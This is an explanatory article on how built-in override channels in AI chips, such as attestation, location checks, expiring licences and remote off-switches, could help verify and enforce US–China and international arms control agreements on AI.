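# Built-in override channels in AI systems as arms control verification tools

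## What an override channel is and what arms control verification needs

An override channel is a built-in mechanism that lets someone other than the operator query, restrict or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It may be in the processors that run the system, in the software around a model, or in a weapon that a model steers. An override channel that can stop the chip, model or weapon from working is an off-switch. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed using override channels in arms control, in which rival states agree to limit their weapons or military programmes. A government that had accepted a limit on AI could let its rival query its chips, or give up the power to run them on its own. Whether either step would make an agreement more trustworthy depends on what the channel does and who can check it.

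### Chips, models and keys

An AI chip is a specialised processor that companies install by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. To train a model, the chips work through huge quantities of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Running the trained model to answer a question or do a task needs much less traffic between chips than training does. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

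Most proposals start from the chips because the other ingredients, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and can cross a border in seconds. Chips are also physical objects whose supply a few companies dominate: Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in chipmaking machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, while a leading developer might use more than 100,000 of them. Rules on these chips would therefore affect few other users. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) conceded that once somebody has trained a model in breach of a rule, others can copy its weights undetectably, and his scheme covers only the training of models.

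A private key is a long secret number that its owner can use to sign digital messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. In attestation, the device signs a statement about its identity, software, location or activity, and an outsider checks the signature. With an operating licence, an outsider signs a time-limited permission, which the chip checks, and the chip slows down or stops when the permission runs out. The key holder is the state or body that uses its signature to issue licences, change the rules or trigger a shutdown.

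### Verification, enforcement and commitment

Verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with an agreement. Mittelsteadt (2021) uses this United Nations definition in *AI Verification* and warns that computer scientists use the same word for testing whether software behaves as expected. Enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach, whether or not anyone has proved it. A commitment device makes breaking a promise later either impossible or damaging to the party that made it.

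Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without telling the other beforehand. One kind of chip keeps a signed count of the operations it performs and reports the total. It doesn't block forbidden jobs, but it leaves evidence of them, so it serves verification. Another kind enforces the limit by stopping there unless it holds a current licence, much as a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, blocks use without authorisation. But if the owner's own government issues the licence, the rival state learns nothing, and the government can lift the limit whenever it likes. If the chip instead requires signatures from both governments for any new licence or rule, its owner cannot unlock it alone, which makes the agreement harder to break.

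One piece of hardware could do all of this, which is partly why the literature tends not to distinguish between the functions. O'Gara and colleagues expect licensing to build confidence that others are complying. That follows only if each state can confirm that the lock is on all of the other's relevant chips and still works, which is itself a verification task. Verification can also depend on licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a widely cited report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed licences partly as a sanction for users who refuse to take part in a legally required check.

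There is still a serious argument for preventing violations rather than relying on evidence of them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single violation can do irreversible damage or leave the violator too strong for anyone to punish. Proof afterwards would then be of little use. But a lock restricts only the chips that have it. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs. A state with enough unlocked chips commits to little by locking the rest.

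### The override as instrument and as obligation

One state can use an override to check or restrain another, but a treaty can also require the override itself. States might agree that a human must be able to halt every armed drone, or that every large model must have a working shutdown procedure. Inspectors would then have to examine the override, since a treaty requirement is not evidence that it exists.

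The most recent understanding between Washington and Beijing concerns human involvement in military decisions that use AI. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in such decisions, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he named no way for either side to check the other's compliance.

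Inspectors would have difficulty checking a weapon for AI because the software leaves no outward mark, even experts can fail to understand its code, and armed forces guard it closely. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes inspecting only part of the machine. Inspectors would treat the secret parts, including the operating system, as closed boxes that may contain AI. They would get full access only to the subsystems that matter, such as the one that releases a weapon, and would trace where its instructions come from. The weapon passes if every command traces back to a human source, but if a command can come from a closed box, inspectors must assume that an AI could have sent it. Because an owner could change the software after an inspection, Mittelsteadt also wants methods for confirming that the inspected code is still in place. He presents these ideas as possibilities for engineers to test.

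### What a working regime needs

A rule can be verified only if it specifies something an inspector can check, which "develop AI responsibly" does not. Shavit lists properties that monitoring might establish: the total computation used, whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, how much of the training used a particular technique, and how the finished model scores on agreed tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a narrower rule, which would require the United States and China to declare in advance, and open to monitoring, any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. Daley chose this rule because it requires advance notice but lets both sides keep developing AI, which makes it easier to agree on than a cap.

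Verification also needs evidence. Shavit assumes that an opponent will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, so a good chance of exposure should deter it. In his scheme, each chip occasionally stores a snapshot of the weights in its memory, the developer keeps a record of the training, and inspectors test whether the record accounts for the snapshots on a random sample of chips. A small sample can be enough. If one chip in a hundred took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about one time in twenty. But sampling covers only the chips on the inspectors' list, so checks at declared facilities, the sites a state has reported to the verifying body, cannot find chips at undeclared ones. Shavit therefore also wants the producing countries to track every chip from the factory onwards.

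Verification must produce evidence early enough for the other side to act on it. Mittelsteadt quotes the standard that Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, set for nuclear treaties, which is that the other side should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator its benefit. This standard allows some violations to go undetected, provided the violator gains no significant advantage. Timely detection is hard for AI because a training run may last only weeks. Shavit's inspectors would learn whether a forbidden run took place in the past few months, but by then copies of the weights could be anywhere. Frequent checks, or reports during training, would come closer to meeting Nitze's standard.

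Somebody must also be ready to act on what the inspectors find. In Daley's model regime, a jointly governed secretariat compares tamper-evident records, on which interference leaves traces, with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the records do not match the other evidence, the secretariat asks for access. The parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow from it. An override channel cannot replace that political decision, although the parties could use an off-switch to carry it out.

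### The trade-off between transparency and security

States seldom accept inspections, even if inspections can deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give an explanation that is directly relevant to AI. A deal has to be transparent enough for the monitoring side to trust it and safe enough for the inspected side to accept it. The access that makes a deal transparent often also makes it less safe. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

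Their model makes this precise. One state can arm secretly, and the other can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. When the arming state stays closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is what the deal saves both sides by avoiding conflict and arming. λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt. G is what a newly armed state gains compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented figures, if λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the weight on the punishment from 0.28 to 0.82. If the arming state can also open itself to inspection in the model, doing so raises τ, but it may also leave that state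 worse off in any later conflict and its rival better off. Where that shift is large, no degree of openness satisfies both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, they argue, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared exposing its own weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most deals covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own. Daley adds the test-ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspectors to verify.

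Some earlier scholars put most of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because each side refuses sufficiently intrusive monitoring. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from a change of leader or unrest can make agreements possible, some with light monitoring and others with intrusive monitoring.

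For AI, the secrets at risk are the weights, the training data and the methods. Attestation might ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because a chip could sign the statement "this run stayed below the limit" and disclose nothing else. The rival can trust that statement only as far as it trusts that nobody has tampered with the chip. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips sufficient if inspectors can visit occasionally. Without visits, the chips would have to be close to "tamper-proof", meaning that attempts to interfere with them fail. Ansari also favours the tamper-evident standard and likens it to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would therefore still have to enter the data centre, though they may need to see less there. Daley is more pessimistic, because better AI analysis helps inspectors to detect cheating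 but also to infer secrets from whatever they see.

Monitoring AI might also produce false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman's model excludes by assuming that a state that is not arming never appears to be. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study that measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

### From Shavit to flexHEG

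Shavit's March 2023 paper was the first to set out the idea in technical detail. The chips it describes produce evidence but are never disabled. In January 2024, CNAS approached the subject through American export controls. Its immediate concern was smuggled chips, and it covered operating licences as well as verification. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough, and saw international agreements as a later use.

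In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues made multilateral use central to their proposal for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. This add-on would monitor an AI chip and could prove or enforce compliance with agreed rules. It would accept a change to those rules only if a set number of authorised parties had signed it. With this addition, the proposals covered commitment as well as evidence and control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also raises the possibility of chips that no one can use without cryptographic consent from several parties.

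In an April 2026 survey, Ansari sorted 20 verification mechanisms by readiness and found that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available today, but each company's records cover only its own customers. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes both Chinese and Western scholars, examined how the two countries might turn broad aims into checkable claims. They concluded that workable arrangements still require research and testing.

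### Treaties in force

No treaty in force appears to use an override channel in an AI system to check compliance, or to require such a channel and have others verify it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where any one country can block a decision, ended on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. The participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

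The only legally binding international treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than arms control. It had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed the European Union's ratification of 15 May but no date of entry into force.

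## Attestation of chips and their workloads

Attestation is the override channel closest to arms control verification, because it produces only a statement that an outsider can check. Nvidia already sells it as part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect data while a chip is processing it. These features let a hospital, for example, rent another company's machines without exposing patient records. Under a treaty, a rival state would request the statement, and the chip's owner might have good reason to falsify it.

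Today's chips can give good evidence of their identity and software, rough evidence of their location and very little evidence of what they have computed.

### Challenge, answer and check

According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private key into each chip during manufacture, and no software can read it. To check a chip later, a verifier sends it a challenge that includes a new random number. The chip then computes hashes of its firmware (its built-in software) and settings. A hash is a short string calculated from a larger piece of data. Changing even one character of the data produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the data. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number and returns them. Because the number is new, the owner cannot pass off a recording of an earlier answer.

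The verifier checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's certificate. It then compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes approved software should produce. If they match, a commercial customer sends the machine the secrets the job needs, such as the key to an encrypted model.

Nvidia describes this exchange as typically a one-time event at start-up, which suits customers because it does not delay their later requests. An arms inspector would want to repeat it at unpredictable times, since passing once is weak evidence of compliance days later. Inspectors would also need a rule for chips that do not respond, which may be working on a forbidden model but may also be broken or not yet unpacked.

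Slower performance is unlikely to be the main obstacle. When Nvidia ran a large language model on its B300 chips, confidential computing reduced the output per chip by 1% to 7.5%. The tests covered answering requests but not training.

### Which chip and which software

A correct answer shows that a genuine chip was running approved firmware when it signed. A verifier with a register of chips could use such answers to confirm that the listed chips still exist and that nobody has replaced their firmware. The answers do not show whether the approved firmware has faults or hidden functions, or how many other chips the state owns.

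Someone also has to decide which hardware and software count as approved. On Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, the check covers processors, network cards, drivers and the running workload, and Nvidia supplies the reference values. A hospital would have little reason to object to this, but a Chinese inspector would be relying on an American company to define approved software. An American inspector looking at Huawei's chips would have the same problem. Publishing the software for both sides to read would help, but they would still have to trust the chip it runs on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

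Large training runs are harder to attest because the check has to cover many chips working together. Confidential computing now supports jobs spread over several AI chips, although Ansari, citing a 2024 source, reported in April 2026 that it did not yet do so. Nvidia's older H100 and H200 machines now have a mode that protects eight AI chips and four switches together, but Nvidia left the links between the chips unencrypted to improve performance. The later B200 and B300 machines encrypt those links, again for up to eight chips. Nvidia says that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack, protects 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors as one unit, and that the platform's chips are "in full production".

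A training run on 100,000 chips would still need nearly 1,400 of those racks. At a conference in June, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's method for extending confidential computing across several machines. They also listed unsolved problems, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards and the difficulty of binding components together so that nobody can substitute one for another. The limit that Ansari reported therefore no longer applies to servers and racks, but Nvidia has not published a demonstration on a whole frontier training cluster.

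Physical security has improved less. People with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial attestation. Nvidia does not design confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks, as Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A business customer can often accept that risk, because the cloud company guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. In an arms inspection, the state under suspicion owns the building, employs the guards and can keep a chip in a laboratory for as long as it likes. If it obtains the private key, it can sign any statement, and the verifier's check will still succeed.

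How much this matters depends partly on scale. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically take apart thousands of chips individually, and worries more about someone compromising a whole production run. If each stolen key falsifies only one chip's answers, hiding a cluster of 10,000 chips would take 10,000 thefts, but a flaw common to all the chips would remove that protection. In the Lawfare article *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but thinks it might be "foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

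### Where the chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The chip cannot be further away than a signal could have travelled, there and back, in that time:

d ≤ c(t − p)/2.

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light, t is the time until the reply arrives and p is the shortest time in which the chip could have computed its answer. Suppose a server in Frankfurt gets a reply after 10 milliseconds and the computing time is negligible. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 km of Frankfurt. It cannot be in China, but it could be almost anywhere in central or western Europe. It is probably much closer than 1,500 km, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the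 speed of light and seldom take the most direct route.

An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply to a server but cannot make it look nearer, so only a fast reply is evidence of location. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Ansari cites a 2024 study in which Brass and Aarne estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

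The Chip Security Act, an American measure against chip smuggling, also concerns location. The technique is best suited to detecting smuggling, because export officials mainly want to know which country a chip is in. A treaty inspector needs to know which building it is in, and a declared facility and a hidden one 50 km away could both be within the permitted distance.

Measuring delay also locates only the device that answers. An owner who has copied the chip's key into another device can have that device answer from the declared site while the chip works elsewhere. Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying the chip by small physical differences left over from manufacturing. In their test, many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Before a chip is sold, a registrar would run the race with many random starting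 values and record the results. The verifier would later pick a recorded starting value it had not used before, ask for a new run and compare the result with the record.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, running each chip ten times with each of two starting values, for a total of 480 runs. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). This is promising for a first attempt, but 24 chips are very few. If the true rate were 98.5%, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500 of them. Tee and Happel have also not established that the fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, warms up or moves, or that nobody could simulate it.

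Timing is another difficulty for location checks. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% uncertainty in that time, or 29 milliseconds, corresponds to about 4,350 km of distance. To support a useful location check, the fingerprint would have to run much faster or take a very predictable amount of time.

### What the chip has computed

Attestation is weakest at verifying what states do with their chips, which is what an arms control agreement would mostly restrict. A hash can identify the program a chip loaded, but the same program can train a small model or a very large one, depending on the data and how long it runs.

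One option is to meter a chip's operations, memory traffic and power use. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for all three, but their designers meant them for finding faults and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a determined cheat. A flexHEG would do the metering in a separate protected processor, but no working prototype of such a meter exists.

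Another option is for both sides to agree on a program that does the checking. Each side reads the program beforehand, attestation confirms that this exact program ran, and the program releases only the information they agreed to share. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated this approach with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them having to show its data to the others. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this at scale today. However, all the participants wanted the exercise to succeed, so it tested the method's privacy more than its resistance to cheating.

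Software classifiers can also guess the type of workload from outside signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the workload.

Even reliable evidence about one job cannot show that no violation took place, which is mainly what the parties to a treaty want to know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a method for showing this, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, the verifier tests the register, and the two sides check whether the remaining chip time is enough for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours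 in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 7 million of them, only 200,000 remain, so a training run that needs a million cannot have taken place on those chips.

The verifier would test the register by repeating some of the declared work. This would require a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They expect this kind of verification to be difficult overall, and to become harder as developers find ways to train models with less computation or across several sites.

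The accounting also covers only registered chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains why unregistered chips matter more for rules on using models than for rules on large training runs. Running a trained model takes relatively few chips, so a verifier would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident about how states use their models. A large training run normally needs far more hardware, which leaves somewhat more room for gaps in monitoring.

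### How ready the techniques are

Ansari's taxonomy rates each of its 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable" (working prototypes or products exist), "near-term" (it needs engineering work but no fundamental research), "requires R&D" (it is plausible but has no working prototype), or "speculative" (there is no clear path to building it). The table gives Ansari's ratings for the six verification mechanisms, and for location tracking and on-chip metering, which the taxonomy lists under monitoring.

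| Mechanism | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | What equipment is on the site | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation | That a chip is genuine and runs approved software | Near-term using commercial features; requires R&D to resist a hostile state |
| Location by signal delay | The chip's greatest possible distance from a server | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong resistance to tampering |
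| On-chip metering | How many operations the chip has performed | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation | Agreed facts about a job, without revealing the rest | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | That the declared process produced the model | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG records | What a monitored chip did or did not do | Requires R&D |
| Multiparty control | That all parties approved a run before it began | Speculative |

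Physical inspection, which depends on people, is the only one of the eight that Ansari considers deployable now. The mismatch Ansari found between what treaties need and what is ready comes largely from who controls the evidence. A government can use cloud records kept by its own companies because it has legal power over them. A treaty partner has no such power, and the devices that would let it avoid relying on the other side's honesty are mostly still designs.

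The long lead time makes the mismatch worse. Ansari adds four years to CNAS's estimate of development time so that enough of the new chips can come into use, for a total of six to eight years or more. Governments can demand such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. That leverage fades by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one, so although the dates are rough, there is little room for a late start.

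The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, not an expert panel's, and Ansari acknowledges that secret or proprietary work may be further along. The outdated statement about multi-chip jobs shows how quickly a survey like this can age. It does little to change the rating for workload attestation, because Nvidia's newer products cover more chips but their protection has not been shown to hold against a state that possesses the chips.

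### Evidence from outside the chip

Most published plans do not rely on the chip alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and seven use on-site inspectors. Four include on-chip verification, and all four combine it with inspectors and with devices elsewhere in the data centre.

Harack and Trager's Oxford group sees several advantages in those separate devices. A new mechanism inside AI chips would take years to spread and might need help from Nvidia or Huawei. A separate device can do one narrow job, such as recording network traffic, and can be made with older, simpler manufacturing methods. Rival states could build it together or test it thoroughly afterwards. The group thinks such devices might be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, but says the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale are unknown.

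In the Oxford scheme, the devices on the inspected data centre's network turn the data passing through into cryptographic commitments, which are short strings, such as hashes, that fix what the data were without revealing them. The verifier receives the commitments and the operator keeps the data. Later the operator takes the data to a second data centre on neutral territory, which both sides have inspected and continue to oversee. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and then test whether the work followed the rules. Both sides learn the result without the verifier seeing the data or the operator seeing the tests, which it could otherwise prepare for.

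Harack and colleagues believe that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable in this way. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split training efficiently among many small sites. The chips' own confidential computing could provide a second set of commitments, so a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

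The scheme is still demanding, because the two states would have to inspect all the hardware, watch it continuously for tampering and agree on a place where both would bring their most valuable secrets. The same report notes that few if any institutions can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. It also says the method may not work for computations that use outside tools such as the internet, which is a serious restriction now that AI agents routinely use them.

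*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers attaching the recording devices to individual chips, to servers or to larger groups of machines. Devices placed further from the chips capture less of the computation, but fewer are needed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a gateway on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the content of all traffic in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier can later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work accounts for them. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at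 least one false record, however much traffic there is.

The design is new in that the two sides do not have to trust any processor in common. Each relies on its own components and checks the other's through passive optical splitters, which send a copy of a light signal down a second fibre. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, but cannot alter them on the way.

The gateway must also prevent hidden messages. It releases data on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries no information, and it replaces certain technical fields in each packet with random numbers. To keep either side from choosing those numbers, each side commits to a value before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their values, and the gateway combines them.

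So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues measured the performance only of a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built traffic filters that keep up with such connections, so the speed looks achievable, but the complete setup still needs empirical testing, according to the paper.

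Its other figures are estimates. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the operator might have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, even assuming very wasteful storage.

The largest weakness is in the AI models' answers. Rounding in the arithmetic can make the same model give slightly different results on different runs. A verifier who repeats the work must tolerate those differences, and an operator could hide information in them. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, the paper's worst-case estimate of the leak is about 40 megabits per second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model out of the building in less than three days. Exactly repeatable arithmetic would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for it in 2026 along with one of its large models.

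The gateway records what enters and leaves the data centre, so it cannot by itself reveal a forbidden run whose results stay inside. It also works only if the building has no other outside connection, which inspectors would have to confirm by examining it.

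## Remote shutdown and expiring licences on AI chips

Attestation and network recorders do not stop an AI chip from running, but with the published off-switch designs, a key holder could stop the chip remotely, long after installation and perhaps in another country. The designs differ most in what happens when the chip receives no message. This affects who bears the consequences of a mistake and what an outsider can conclude about a chip that should be off.

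### How the designs work

In the simplest design, the key holder sends a signed stop command and the chip shuts down. Delivery would depend on the cooperation of the owner the command is meant to restrain. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, note that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip and could block the message. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds that there is no reliable way to signal to shielded chips in unknown places without an internet connection.

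An operating licence avoids this problem by making "off" the default, so the key holder can stop the chip by not renewing the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a chip that starts with an allowance of zero when the owner switches it on. The chip produces a random number, the owner passes it to the key holder, and the key holder signs a licence valid only for that number. Once the chip has checked the signature, it raises its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and the chip stops working when none is left.

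The owner can deliver a licence by any route, including on a storage device carried by hand, so the chip can stay offline. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, called a similar mechanism "offline licensing".

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that puts the licence check in the chip's firmware and relies on security features that chips already have. This version would be the quickest to introduce. The embedded version instead builds thousands of independent checks into each new chip, so that the failure of one does not unlock the rest. Ten thousand checks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100. Issuing the licences would be a large operation. In the paper's example, a million chips with a thousand checks each need two licences per check per day, or 2 billion licences a day.

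An allowance can be a period of time or an amount of work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each chip a budget of operations, so that a large training run could continue only with renewed approval, and presents this as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies. This budget directly limits the size of a training run, but it has no expiry date. An idle chip keeps its allowance, so a key holder who refuses to renew it cannot say when the chip will stop. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that usage reports could reduce this problem. A secure clock in the chip would allow licences that expire on a set date.

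Region locking uses the timing check on location to restrict where a chip can operate. The chip works normally only if a trusted server, called a landmark, replies to its messages quickly enough, so whoever runs the landmarks decides where chips may operate. If the messages identify individual chips, the landmark's operator could also shut down a particular chip by not replying to it. To guard against this, Petrie and colleagues suggest making the messages anonymous or letting chips accept landmarks run by several states, though they concede that an operator might ignore anonymous messages.

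The flexHEG design is the most general. It places a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can examine the data and instructions going in and out. It can sign claims about what the chip has done and block work that breaks a rule or lacks a licence. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If the enclosure detects interference, it erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs claims, and can permanently disable the AI chip. The designers keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

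According to Petrie and Aarne, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, but guaranteeing how a chip will be used in the future requires an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can remove the restriction. Otherwise, a state that decided to leave the agreement could openly break the seals and remove the restriction.

A flexHEG rule would usually apply to every owner equally, whereas a licence lets the key holder single out one owner. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues consider a "baseline ruleset" that would always permit some work, such as jobs on very small clusters or the running of approved models. However, nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, because owners could decline the update. A baseline would also make "off" harder to define, since a chip with a lapsed licence might still be running permitted work.

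### When communication fails

If a damaged cable cuts a data centre off from the key holder, chips that wait for a stop command keep running, and the risk falls on whoever was relying on being able to stop them. If the chips need a licence instead, they stop once their allowance runs out, and the owner and the owner's customers bear the loss. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so stopping a cluster of 100,000 would leave roughly $3 billion of chips idle.

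A forbidden training run continues if an official forgets to send a stop command. Forgetting to renew a licence instead stops lawful work, and the owner may not know whether this was an oversight or a sanction. The embedded design would also need a new licence after every power cut, because its allowance resets to zero. In the worst case, the key holder loses every copy of the signing key, and all the chips that depend on it become useless. The paper therefore recommends several encrypted backups in different places, although every copy needs protection from theft.

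Longer licences make accidents less disruptive but weaken the off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests a validity of several days, to give people time to restore communication or deliver licences another way. The firmware proposal would let a chip store spare licences for the same reason. But a chip can keep using the licences it holds after the key holder refuses to issue more. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for three months, longer than some training runs last. Very short licences are a burden for isolated sites, though one-way data links could bring in frequent renewals without letting any information out.

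### Whether an off-switch verifies anything

An inspector can verify that a chip is off by checking on site that it has no power. The evidence comes from the inspection, so it is equally good if the owner simply unplugged the chip. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to verify the same thing without a visit. If a state could prove that it had issued no operating licence for a chip, others could conclude that the chip was not running.

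The conclusion holds only if the chip has a working lock and no allowance left. It is also difficult to prove that no licence was signed. Anyone can prove that a licence exists by showing it, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving the absence of a signature would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. A state that must itself sign each licence is in a better position, because it knows what it has signed unless someone has stolen its key.

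Switching a chip off also removes a source of evidence, since a chip without power cannot answer an attestation challenge. A flexHEG could log when it was on and off. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that owners explain the off periods to inspectors, because someone might have tampered with the device while it was off.

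Usually, an outsider would infer that a chip was off without inspecting it. The key holder knows that it refused a new licence and that the old one should have expired, but it has no evidence of the chip's actual condition. How reliable the inference is depends on how hard the lock is to break. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* focuses on locks that could resist a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. Its more ambitious test is whether a lock could resist a state that possesses the chips and openly tries to unlock them. A lock used to verify a treaty would have to pass a similar test.

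The locks might also fail together. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has found a flaw common to 20,000 chips with expired licences. The state then faces a 5% chance that all 20,000 are running, even though the expected number of working chips, 1,000, might be tolerable.

Missing chips are the hardest case for inspectors and the one where a licence could help most. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". Under an agreement that relied on evidence alone, a government could move chips to a secret data centre and report them as lost, which would be believable as long as some chips really do go missing. An honest government could not easily prove that a loss was genuine.

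If the key holder verifiably refused licences to the missing chips, it would matter less to the other side whether they had been lost or hidden. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could rebuild confidence after a genuine loss. An honest government would give up nothing by agreeing, because it no longer has the chips, but a government that had hidden them could no longer use them.

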